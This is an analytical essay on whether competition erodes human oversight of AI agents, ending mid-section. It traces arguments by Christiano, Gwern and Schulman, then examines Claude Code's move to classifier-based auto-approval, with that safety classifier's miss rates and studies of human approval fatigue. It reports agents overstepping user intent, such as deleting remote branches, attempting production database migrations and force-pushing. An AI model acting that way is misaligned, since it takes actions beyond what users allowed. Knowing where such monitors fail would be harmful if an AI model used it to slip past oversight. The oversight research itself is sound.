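# AI agents since 2024 as a test of whether competition removes human oversight

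## The prediction that competition will remove human approval

An AI agent is a system that acts on its own to pursue a goal someone has given it. If a user reports a broken website, a chatbot will suggest a cause, while an agent will open the site's files, find the fault, rewrite the code and check that the page loads. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* adds the condition that, in certain defined circumstances, a reasonable user could trust the system to pursue complex goals on their behalf.

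Since 2024, two kinds of agent have come into common use at work. Coding agents edit files, run commands and test software to complete a programming task. Computer-use agents operate a browser or desktop by clicking and typing as a person would, so they can fill in forms or order groceries on sites built for people. Either kind can run as a background agent, which works unattended, often on a remote machine, and returns a finished result.

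People can check an agent's work while it is going on or after it is done. The usual check during the work is the permission prompt, in which the agent asks the user to allow or refuse one specific action, such as deleting a folder, and waits for the answer. Auto-approve is any setting that lets actions run without a prompt. In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, a separate AI classifier allows or blocks each action in the user's place.

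Checking work afterwards is an older practice than AI agents. Programmers who share a codebase submit each proposed change as a pull request. A colleague reads it and may ask for corrections, and then someone merges it into the shared code. If the change turns out badly, they can revert (undo) it. There is a "human in the loop" when a person must approve an action before it takes effect, whether by answering a prompt or by signing off a pull request.

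Well before coding agents were on sale, AI safety researchers were arguing about how long human approval of AI systems' actions could last. Pessimists raise the competitiveness objection, which is that AI systems that depend on human approval will lose out to systems that do not, so people will stop requiring it.

Driverless taxis are a simple example of the pressure to remove human approval. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a taxi is useless if the rider has to specify every action, and that a car about to crash has no time to consult anyone. The autonomy that makes the taxi work also reduces human control over it. A coding agent, by contrast, can nearly always wait for an answer, so whether it does depends on how much delay people will tolerate.

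### Christiano's agents and their critic

The objection developed as a reply to a proposal by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). In the 2010s he was looking for an alternative to machines that pursue long-term goals of their own, and he proposed what he called the act-based agent. He describes it in *Act based agents*, an essay on Arbital, a site that hosted much of this debate, as an agent that serves its user's short-term preferences.

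The forum post *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains "short-term preferences-on-reflection" as what a person would choose for the near future after thinking the choice over at length, so "short-term" here doesn't mean hasty. It gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network proposes immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the next move it picks after a very long search.

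Christiano liked this design because it tolerates mistakes. Even an agent that barely understands people can work out that its user would not approve of being killed. The drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano thought users could keep up by relying on other AI systems and delegating to people they trusted, and it seemed fine to him if a human took a few days over a decision that an AI could make in seconds. He thought human involvement had to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it is now.

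Arbital's *Approval directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure. Christiano imagines an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

In an online exchange with Christiano, a critic agreed that act-based agents might need fewer confident answers to hard philosophical questions, but doubted that they would win in the long run. Because they depended on humans, they would probably be at a serious disadvantage to fully autonomous systems in some important area, such as speed, creativity, warfare, self-improvement or space travel, and so could lose even if they were perfectly safe.

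The critic also mentioned a more mundane route to the same result, in which act-based agents become fully autonomous because their owners are careless. The critic was discussing competition to colonize the universe, a very different situation from a developer clicking "always allow". But the settings of present-day agents do provide a test of whether owners are careless.

Christiano replied that he saw no reason why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage against an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), though he did see why a system that merely imitates people would be. Ideally, developers would prepare the necessary data in advance, so the running system would not need to ask anyone anything. He wasn't sure this was possible, but he also wasn't sure it was necessary, so long as people could tolerate an overhead from oversight of under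 1%. He gave this figure as a condition of his argument and had not measured it on a working agent.

### Gwern's argument that agents beat tools

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the economic case at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which argued against a slightly different idea, tool AI. A tool AI computes answers and leaves every action to people, much as Google Maps suggests a route that the driver can ignore. Some people hoped that tools would deliver the benefits of advanced AI without the danger. Gwern thought users of agents would outcompete users of tools.

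The prediction rests partly on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As you speed up some steps of a process, the others eventually take up most of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, improving the algorithm can't make the system more than twice as fast. A rival system without the overseer doesn't have this limit. As the AI improves, the gain from removing the person grows, and at some point it can justify using an AI that is worse in other respects.

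Gwern's best historical example is "advanced chess", in which humans play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly selected among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Gwern also describes work pressure slowly reducing American drone operators' control to rubber-stamping.

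The essay also makes an argument about intelligence. An agent that can choose which data to look at and which experiments to run will learn more from less data, and it can do anything a tool can because it can always decline to act. I think it is fair to set this argument aside when considering permission prompts.

since a coding agent that stops before each command still chooses the commands itself.

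Gwern allowed that legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though the pressure would always be there. That caveat makes the forecast hard to refute, because a company that keeps its human approvals may only be resisting a pressure that still exists. A more recent restatement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says more bluntly that the labs are trying to make AIs agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

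### What approval costs

Christiano's 1% and Gwern's bottleneck are both claims about oversight overhead, the time or money that human checking adds, as a share of the cost of the whole task. Let W be the cost of the task with nobody checking, and H what human checking adds. Then:

overhead = H / (W + H)

In a hypothetical task, an agent works for 60 minutes and stops twelve times for approval. If the user answers each prompt in 30 seconds, checking adds 6 minutes, and the overhead is 6/66, or about 9% of the total time. If the result also waits two hours for a reviewer, checking adds 126 minutes and the overhead rises to 126/186, or 68%, even though nobody has examined anything more closely. For the overhead to stay under 1%, checking could add only about 36 seconds, enough time to answer one of the twelve prompts.

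Measured in money, the approvals for the same task can cost more than the agent. Say the agent costs $5 for the hour and the user's time costs $60 an hour. The six minutes of approvals then cost $6, so the overhead is $6 of the $11 total, or 55%. The two-hour wait may cost nothing in wages if everyone has other work to do. A finance department could therefore reasonably see the approvals as the greater burden, while an impatient developer could reasonably object more to the wait.

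The time overhead of keeping a person in the loop grows as agents get faster. If the agent becomes ten times as fast and the person doesn't change, 6 minutes of work come with 6 minutes of approvals, and the overhead is 50%. An overhead that starts at 1% reaches about 9% when the agent is ten times as fast, and about half when it is a hundred times as fast. These figures follow from Amdahl's law and assume that people go on approving the same number of things per task. If people approve larger pieces of work as agents improve, the overhead can stay flat or fall, and Christiano's figure probably depends on something like that.

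### Schulman's leash

In a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman worried that AI-run companies would operate much faster than human-run ones, which would create strong incentives to hand AIs more decisions. He proposed that AIs ask for human approval rarely, but always before a consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large enough transaction. The AI model itself would enforce this "leash".

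The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just click "OK", so the AI might first have to teach them the background and even quiz them. On the 60-minute task, a ten-minute lesson would put the overhead at 14%. Schulman thought developers could start on this right away, since people already want an assistant to ask before it spends their money or gives their credentials to another site.

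Schulman himself called the idea deeply flawed. He expected the market to remove useful approval, with "a lot of pressure to get rid of this" because stopping to ask makes everything slower. The most serious flaw, he thought, was that regulators, once involved, would come under pressure to stop AIs from doing work they should be allowed to do. He compared this to the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

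### Predicted approval is not a permission prompt

The leash needs a real person at the moment of action, but Christiano's approval-directed agent mostly does not. Hugh, the human overseer, only takes part in a hypothetical rating process, so he can oversee many agents at once without being present. Christiano gave an example from his own programming, a function that had to choose between two methods. He could label some cases by hand and train a model to predict his choice, and the model could also decide when to ask him for more labels.

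He did want Hugh to sometimes make Arthur actually ask when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows the answer, because an agent with that habit will also ask when it only thinks it knows.

So if developers everywhere turn off their permission prompts, that counts directly against approval at run time, including Schulman's leash. It counts much less against Christiano. An approval-directed coding agent might run a thousand ordinary commands without a single prompt and be exactly what he described. Evidence that agents skip consultation when the stakes are high would hurt his proposal more. (An agent that asks less often isn't approval-directed for that reason alone, of course. It may be acting without any estimate of what its user would think.)

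In a discussion on Arbital, one participant argued that if an AI works well with human involvement, you can make one that works well with minimal involvement, given good enough predictions about humans. The other mostly agreed, but insisted that the predictions had to be really accurate, not just reasonable given past data.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains that a powerful AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations of its plans, far more than people could supply, so a learned substitute for the human has to do the evaluating. That leaves the problem of what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the real person's. If an AI is inventing new technology, its plans may also involve concepts that the supervisor has never heard of, and a faithful imitation of the supervisor can't judge them either. This is a competitive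 disadvantage that measuring delays would miss and that removing permission prompts doesn't reduce.

### Four claims inside one prediction

The competitiveness objection sounds like a single forecast. It contains at least four claims:

1. Human approval is costly.
2. Those who cut it gain an advantage.
3. Others then cut it too, because of competition.
4. The cuts make the systems less safe.

Cost is the easiest to measure, at least in principle. The advantage is harder to measure because repairs have to be subtracted from it. A team gains nothing by merging code twice as fast if it spends the time it saved on reverting bad changes.

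The claim about competition is the hardest part of the prediction to test. Companies that sell agents compete with each other, as do companies that use them and employees who want to look productive. Pressure at one of these levels doesn't imply pressure at the others. If a vendor loosens its approval settings soon after a rival does, that suggests competitive pressure, but a statement from the vendor that customers were leaving would be much stronger evidence. Usage figures would also include hobbyists who have no competitors and turn off approval prompts because the prompts annoy them.

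The other three do not necessarily lead to a loss of safety. Gwern expected humans to leave the loop, but doubted that they were always doing much good there and thought it unclear whether a human pilot overseeing an autopilot is a net gain for safety. Showing a loss requires some idea of what the approver would have caught. If an agent deletes a database without asking, but the user would have clicked "allow" anyway, the missing prompt did not cause the harm.

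### Other reasons approval might shrink

Approval could also shrink for reasons that have little to do with competition. For example, users may have learned to trust better models. One trader who responded to Gwern's essay expected autonomy to rise smoothly as systems proved capable and safe, and noted that trading algorithms, already among the most autonomous systems in use, work under tight limits on what they may do. If trust is the explanation, we would expect people to loosen their settings after good experience with an agent and keep them tighter for riskier work, even without competitive pressure. That trust can be misplaced, and Gwern expected people to check a tool's answers less the more they used and trusted it.

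Perhaps the prompts never caught much. A user who sees dozens of requests to run harmless commands will soon approve them by reflex, and then the prompts take time and provide almost no protection. Removing them would confirm that approval slows work, but it would count against the claim that safety suffers without it. However, the reflex may come from having too many prompts, and fewer and better ones, closer to what Schulman had in mind, might have caught more.

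Finally, oversight can change form without shrinking. A developer may stop approving individual commands and instead read the finished pull request, or confine the agent to an isolated environment where its mistakes can do little damage. Competition might even cause this change, if customers want speed and vendors look for a cheaper way to provide the same protection. Counts of permission prompts are therefore a poor measure by themselves. The count falls from twelve to zero when a team replaces twelve prompts with one careful reading of the pull request, which may be better oversight than before, but it also falls to zero if nobody reads the pull request and the team has no oversight at all.

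## Claude Code: from asking before each action to automatic approval

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code still needed the user's approval by default for every file write and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By mid-October, new sessions on any plan normally started with a classifier, rather than the user, approving actions.

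The default changed in the direction the pessimists predicted, in less than seven months. It is harder to say why, because almost all the usage data come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and used much of the data to argue for the change.

### What users did under the old default

Before auto mode existed, many users had already stopped approving each action. They could write allow-rules, which let chosen commands run without a prompt, or start Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which turns off nearly all checks.

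Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and Claude. Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, with no manual approval. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

The researchers interpreted this gradual rise as a steady accumulation of trust, but noted that everyone had started on a default that asked about everything, so some people may simply have eventually changed a setting they never liked. The data also have a selection problem because they cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had run about five or more a day, and some of these very heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

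Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, but the news site The Decoder wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Whether an interruption counts as oversight depends on its cause. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they thought Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Corrections are a form of oversight, but interrupting out of impatience mostly isn't. A user who interrupts one turn in eleven also makes far fewer decisions than one who answers a prompt for every command.

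The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly across model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that better models were not the whole explanation. Users may also have been trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work.

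After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. One of Anthropic's guesses is that people returned from the holidays and moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. If that is right, some of the longest unsupervised runs came from people working on hobby projects, under no competitive pressure.

Claude also stopped on its own to involve the user. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to have the user choose between approaches (35% of its stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These stops are the closest thing in the data to Schulman's leash, because the model decides when a person needs to be involved. Anthropic warned that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and that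 some of its questions may be unnecessary.

Anthropic used these findings to argue that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. A company that sells agents would prefer not to have such rules. The study is also weak evidence for the claim about safety, because it measured what experienced users do, not how many bad actions they catch.

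### How auto mode works

Auto mode is a middle option between asking the user to approve every action and checking nothing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, describes incidents that worried the company. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work stored on a server). In another, it tried to run migrations on a production database. Claude was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

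Suppose a user asks Claude to fix a bug. Claude reads the project's files and edits the code. Neither step goes to the classifier, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits through version control. If Claude then tries to run a script, fetch a web page or change a file outside the project, the classifier checks each action first, unless one of the user's own rules already allows or blocks it.

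Users can set rules that forbid a command, require a prompt for it, or allow it, and these rules apply before the classifier checks the command. But auto mode suspends any allow-rule broad enough to let Claude run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every command beginning with "python", because the classifier would otherwise never check the commands that can do the most damage.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that Claude couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It left out the output because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. A separate probe scans that material and warns Claude about anything suspicious. These omissions also make some actions harder to judge. If Claude tries to cancel "job abc123" and the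 user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't check whether Claude looked the name up or made it up.

The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model evaluates the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also meant missing more of the actions that should have been blocked. Of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

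In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had approved the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier took that as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Anthropic called the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, and "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

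Anthropic has since given the classifier more context about its surroundings. The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research then fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Apollo built these attacks to find weak points, so the 7% isn't comparable with the 17%.

### What it blocks, and when a person comes back

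The March version had more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and bypassing other people's review. By late November the list in Anthropic's documentation was much longer. The classifier now blocks actions such as production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, merging a pull request that no human has approved, and starting another agent with its safety checks turned off.

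Anthropic has, however, loosened one rule. In March it listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch as something auto mode would block. According to its current configuration guide, auto mode now allows pushes to any branch of the repository the user is working in, including the main one, except for force-pushes, pushes that leak secrets, and pushes to branches whose names mark them for deployment. A team's own branch protection still applies, and users can add a rule that restores the approval prompt. If neither is in place, an agent can change the shared code without anyone approving the command or reading a pull request.

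A hard denial is a block that the user can't lift by typing an instruction. The main example is sending sensitive data to an outside destination, which the user can do only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. Most other blocks are soft, and the user can lift them by naming the exact action, such as "force-push this branch". A general request like "clean up the repo" isn't enough. Users can also set their own limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier will enforce them, though Claude Code may lose the instruction when it condenses a long conversation to save space.

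When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return; these limits are not configurable. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt.

When Claude is running unattended, there may be no one to ask for approval. In March, Anthropic's design ended the run in that case. Now Claude keeps working without taking the blocked action.

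Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, although it will still ask if the user's instructions call for it. In February, Anthropic had described Claude's own pauses as an important kind of oversight. Auto mode was meant to replace permission prompts, but it probably also reduces these pauses, which come from the model's uncertainty about what the user wants. A classifier that looks for dangerous commands is not a substitute for them, because it can approve a safe command that doesn't do what the user wanted.

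### From preview to default

Auto mode began as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, who had to switch it on themselves. Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. In June, Anthropic (2026) extended it, again as an opt-in feature, to customers who use Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. In July, it removed the extra step these customers had to take to opt in (Classmethod, *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207*, 2026).

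On August 7, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change took effect on August 14, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. People who had chosen another default kept it, though they might see a one-time prompt to switch. Anyone could go back to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on these plans for the extra computation the classifier uses.

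In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers to give administrators more time to review it, and planned to make it their default within about a month. It missed that target. According to a September 23 version of its *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on Enterprise plans, API keys and the cloud platforms still started in manual mode.

Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code made auto mode the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. A later version was out by October 16 (Anthropic, 2026), so enterprise customers got the new default within about three weeks of that September page. Administrators can still turn auto mode off or set a different default. For organizations that use Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sessions still start in manual mode by default.

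The developer Kunal Ganglani thought hardly anyone had noticed Claude Code's new default. His *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (2026) warned teams that their safeguards might have loosened without anyone approving the change. Calling the change quiet is a little unfair, since Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default starts a session in auto mode. But the developer who sees the notice may not be the person responsible for the company's security.

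On October 22 Anthropic announced a further extension. From the following week, most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode for Pro, Max and Team customers, and Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. (Since Claude Code had already changed over on Enterprise plans, this promise presumably concerned the other apps.)

Automatic approval became the default in most Claude apps about two and a half months after it became the default for programmers. This step goes further than the published evidence. In the same announcement, Anthropic noted that its safety data were specifically for Claude Code. In February, its researchers had explained that programming might be a special case because people can test code, compare versions and review it before release, which makes an agent's mistakes easier to catch. They expected the move away from approving each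 action to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

A few recent changes tightened the controls. In mid-October, Anthropic made some unattended runs that could previously start in auto mode start in manual mode instead. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance. At the end of the month, Anthropic stopped letting users approve a blocked action that they couldn't read in full, for example because the terminal window was too short to show it.

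### What the approval figures show

In arguing for the August change, Anthropic relied heavily on the idea that people had stopped reading the prompts. Users approved 97% of the prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Anthropic also cited a controlled study in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

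People could approve 97% of prompts and still be reading them carefully, since most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. Someone who answers a hundred prompts a day at that rate still refuses three, and those could be the ones that needed refusing.

Rejecting a plan is also a different kind of decision, because the user selects "No, keep planning" and then tells Claude what to change. Many of the 39% are probably ordinary revisions, and few may have had anything to do with safety. Still, people do seem to engage more when they make one decision about a larger piece of work, which is encouraging for Christiano's side of the argument. But some people won't bother with plans either. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, the developer Jeroen Vonk (2026) recalls that he had already given up plan mode in June and moved all his work into auto mode.

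The settings files are better evidence than the approval rate. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed all shell commands, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either used the mode that bypasses checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed.

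Someone who writes a rule allowing all of Python has clearly decided not to read those prompts. The old default had little effect for these users, and auto mode restores a check they had removed. The change is a loss for people who were still reading the prompts and didn't notice the new default. Anthropic's figures don't show how many people that was.

### More pull requests and fewer interruptions

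If dropping human approval gives an advantage, early users of auto mode should have got more done. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted it, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests.

A 25% gain would be a big effect. Producing 25% more pull requests in the same time means spending 20% less time on each, so if the whole gain came from no longer handling approvals, they must have been taking up a fifth of the time. By comparison, Christiano hoped for an overhead under 1%.

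But the figure dates from August 7, a week before the default changed, when customers had auto mode only if they or their employer had switched it on. Developers who look for a way to run agents longer are likely to be heavy users with plenty of work suited to agents, and they might have produced more pull requests anyway. The count also includes bad changes, and Anthropic doesn't account for the time people spent repairing them. It would be much more convincing to compare pull requests from before and after August 14 by people who had never touched the setting.

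Anthropic's other figure is that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default (Vorwerck 2026, *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories on the company's site). This figure has the same selection problem. It is also close to true by definition, because removing most of the prompts lengthens the gaps between interruptions. It reveals a lot about how often the old default needed someone's attention, but very little about how much more work gets done.

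The customer stories are better evidence of the advantage than either number. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. One night he started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. An agent that stops for approval overnight has to wait until someone wakes up. Anthropic picked these customers, and three pull requests might be worth a lot or nothing. But a team that can leave work running overnight has a clear reason not to go back to approving each command.

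### Pressure, trust or annoyance

In Vorwerck's account, people at the three companies mostly complain about the prompts, and nobody mentions a competitor. Nuro's engineers hated babysitting the prompts. Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, had a problem with permission fatigue, and the platform engineering manager at Garner Health found it tedious to maintain lists of approved commands by hand.

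Before auto mode came out, Zhou had started building his own replacement for the approval prompts. It sent each action to a small AI model, approved the routine ones automatically (about 90%), and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. He didn't simply turn the checks off because the company considered this too dangerous on security and legal grounds. At Nuro, annoyance created pressure to remove human approval, but the company's caution kept it in place until auto mode addressed both.

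There are also signs of trust, since the people in these stories are still stricter when more is at stake. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Garner's manager requires Claude to ask him before it sends messages to other people. This is quite close to what Schulman proposed, except that the users themselves decide how much Claude can do without asking.

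Anthropic's API data are less reassuring. In the February study, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Complex tasks aren't necessarily risky, and Claude, which made these classifications, tended to overestimate human involvement. But the pattern suggests that when a task has too many steps, people stop supervising each one, whether or not they trust the agent more.

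Annoyance is hard to separate completely from competition. A prompt is irritating partly because it wastes time, and a developer's time matters more if colleagues are shipping faster. Gusto's team said that removing the prompts had increased its productivity. The competitiveness objection needs evidence that developers felt they would fall behind if they kept approving actions, and Anthropic's data don't show whether anyone felt this.

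Anthropic's motives are no easier to establish. It had commercial reasons to want the change, since models built for long tasks are worth more to customers who can leave them running for hours. Waiving the classifier's cost also removed a reason not to use auto mode. But Anthropic justified the decision by citing safety, interruptions and output, and did not say that customers were leaving for less cautious products. It also doesn't seem to have rushed the change for Enterprise customers, since it let its own deadline pass and kept manual approval as their default for several more weeks.

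Users' motives for choosing automatic approval matter less now than they did in the spring, because it has become the default. Vonk, who chose auto mode in June and was happy with it, pointed out in August that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. A developer who installs Claude Code today gets automatic approval before being annoyed by any prompts or having time to learn whether the agent deserves trust.

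## Tests of how well people catch dangerous agent actions

A permission prompt protects the user only if the user refuses dangerous requests. So whether Claude Code's new default made anyone less safe depends on how many dangerous requests people had been refusing under the old one. Several research groups tried to measure this in 2026, and Anthropic ran the largest experiment.

### The 1,053 testers

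Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the participant approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

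The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, checking the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
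| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had to get past the classifier and then past a person as attentive as these testers, the two together would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, a very small gain for the work of answering every prompt.

People also refused only 5% of the 116 commands the classifier let through, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands, not 6. Presumably some dangerous commands are hard for both people and models to detect.

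The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts of all kinds. The groups differ, but after 50 prompts the testers seem to have been barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than ordinary users are to refuse any prompt.

This is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people who approve many requests stop paying attention to them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation if the command appeared at a random moment, but Anthropic didn't explain how it chose the moment, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers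 approved the command even early on.

### Other people's code

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Approving a strange command in a throwaway environment might be sensible for someone who wants to finish the task. A developer should be more likely to refuse a command that would wipe their own database, but matching the classifier would take a refusal rate six and a half times the testers'.

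Some evidence suggests that higher stakes don't make people read approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in their own work. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported more such approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

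Developers who knew about past accidents weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. People may also have been a little more careful when more was at stake, since only 21% often approved requests to read secrets without close review, compared with 36% for internet access and connected tools. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that ownership would bring refusals anywhere near 89%.

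It is also unclear how many of Anthropic's testers could recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but "paid developers" in the caption on its chart, which the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. If many of them couldn't read shell commands, their score reflects a lack of skill as much as inattention.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and published the result in the same article that announced the new default. Clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest for a classifier to catch. On the 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%, not 11%. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the automated checkers in Claude Code and two rival agents on 128 harder tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, where an ordinary command can be right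 for one target and wrong for another. The checkers do better when the limits of the user's permission are explicit, but in everyday use people often leave those limits vague.

Because each tester faced only one dangerous command, the 13.6% figure is equally consistent with everyone paying attention one time in seven and with one person in seven reading every prompt while the rest read none. In the second case, the old default protected a minority of careful users quite well, and the average hides what they lose when it is removed.

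Willison still accepted the main result. He wrote that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is "clearly not going to result in safe ...". He pointed out that the classifier would have let 11% of the harmful actions through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it had dealt with hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

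### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison used sessions of real work from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that allowed this use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

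Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This deals with the complaint that nothing was at stake, but both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Two equally dangerous modes could produce the same figures. If each mode had 100,000 sessions with ten cases of serious harm, and the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if, for example, a blocked attempt at a dangerous action were enough to flag an auto mode session. To rule it out, Anthropic would need to publish the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode.

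Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was still optional then. Some, like the Gusto engineer who switches it off for production work, approve by hand when a mistake would be serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Long unattended runs could instead make auto mode look worse, since they give an agent more chances to do damage in one session. About half of active terminal users also had rules that let some commands run without review, so a person may never have seen some of the harmful actions in the "manual" group. The comparison gives no sign that auto mode caused a surge in serious accidents, but it can't establish that auto mode prevented any.

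Apollo Research's outside testing helped Anthropic strengthen the classifier, but it involved no comparison with human reviewers.

### When judging is the whole job

People do far better in some independent experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

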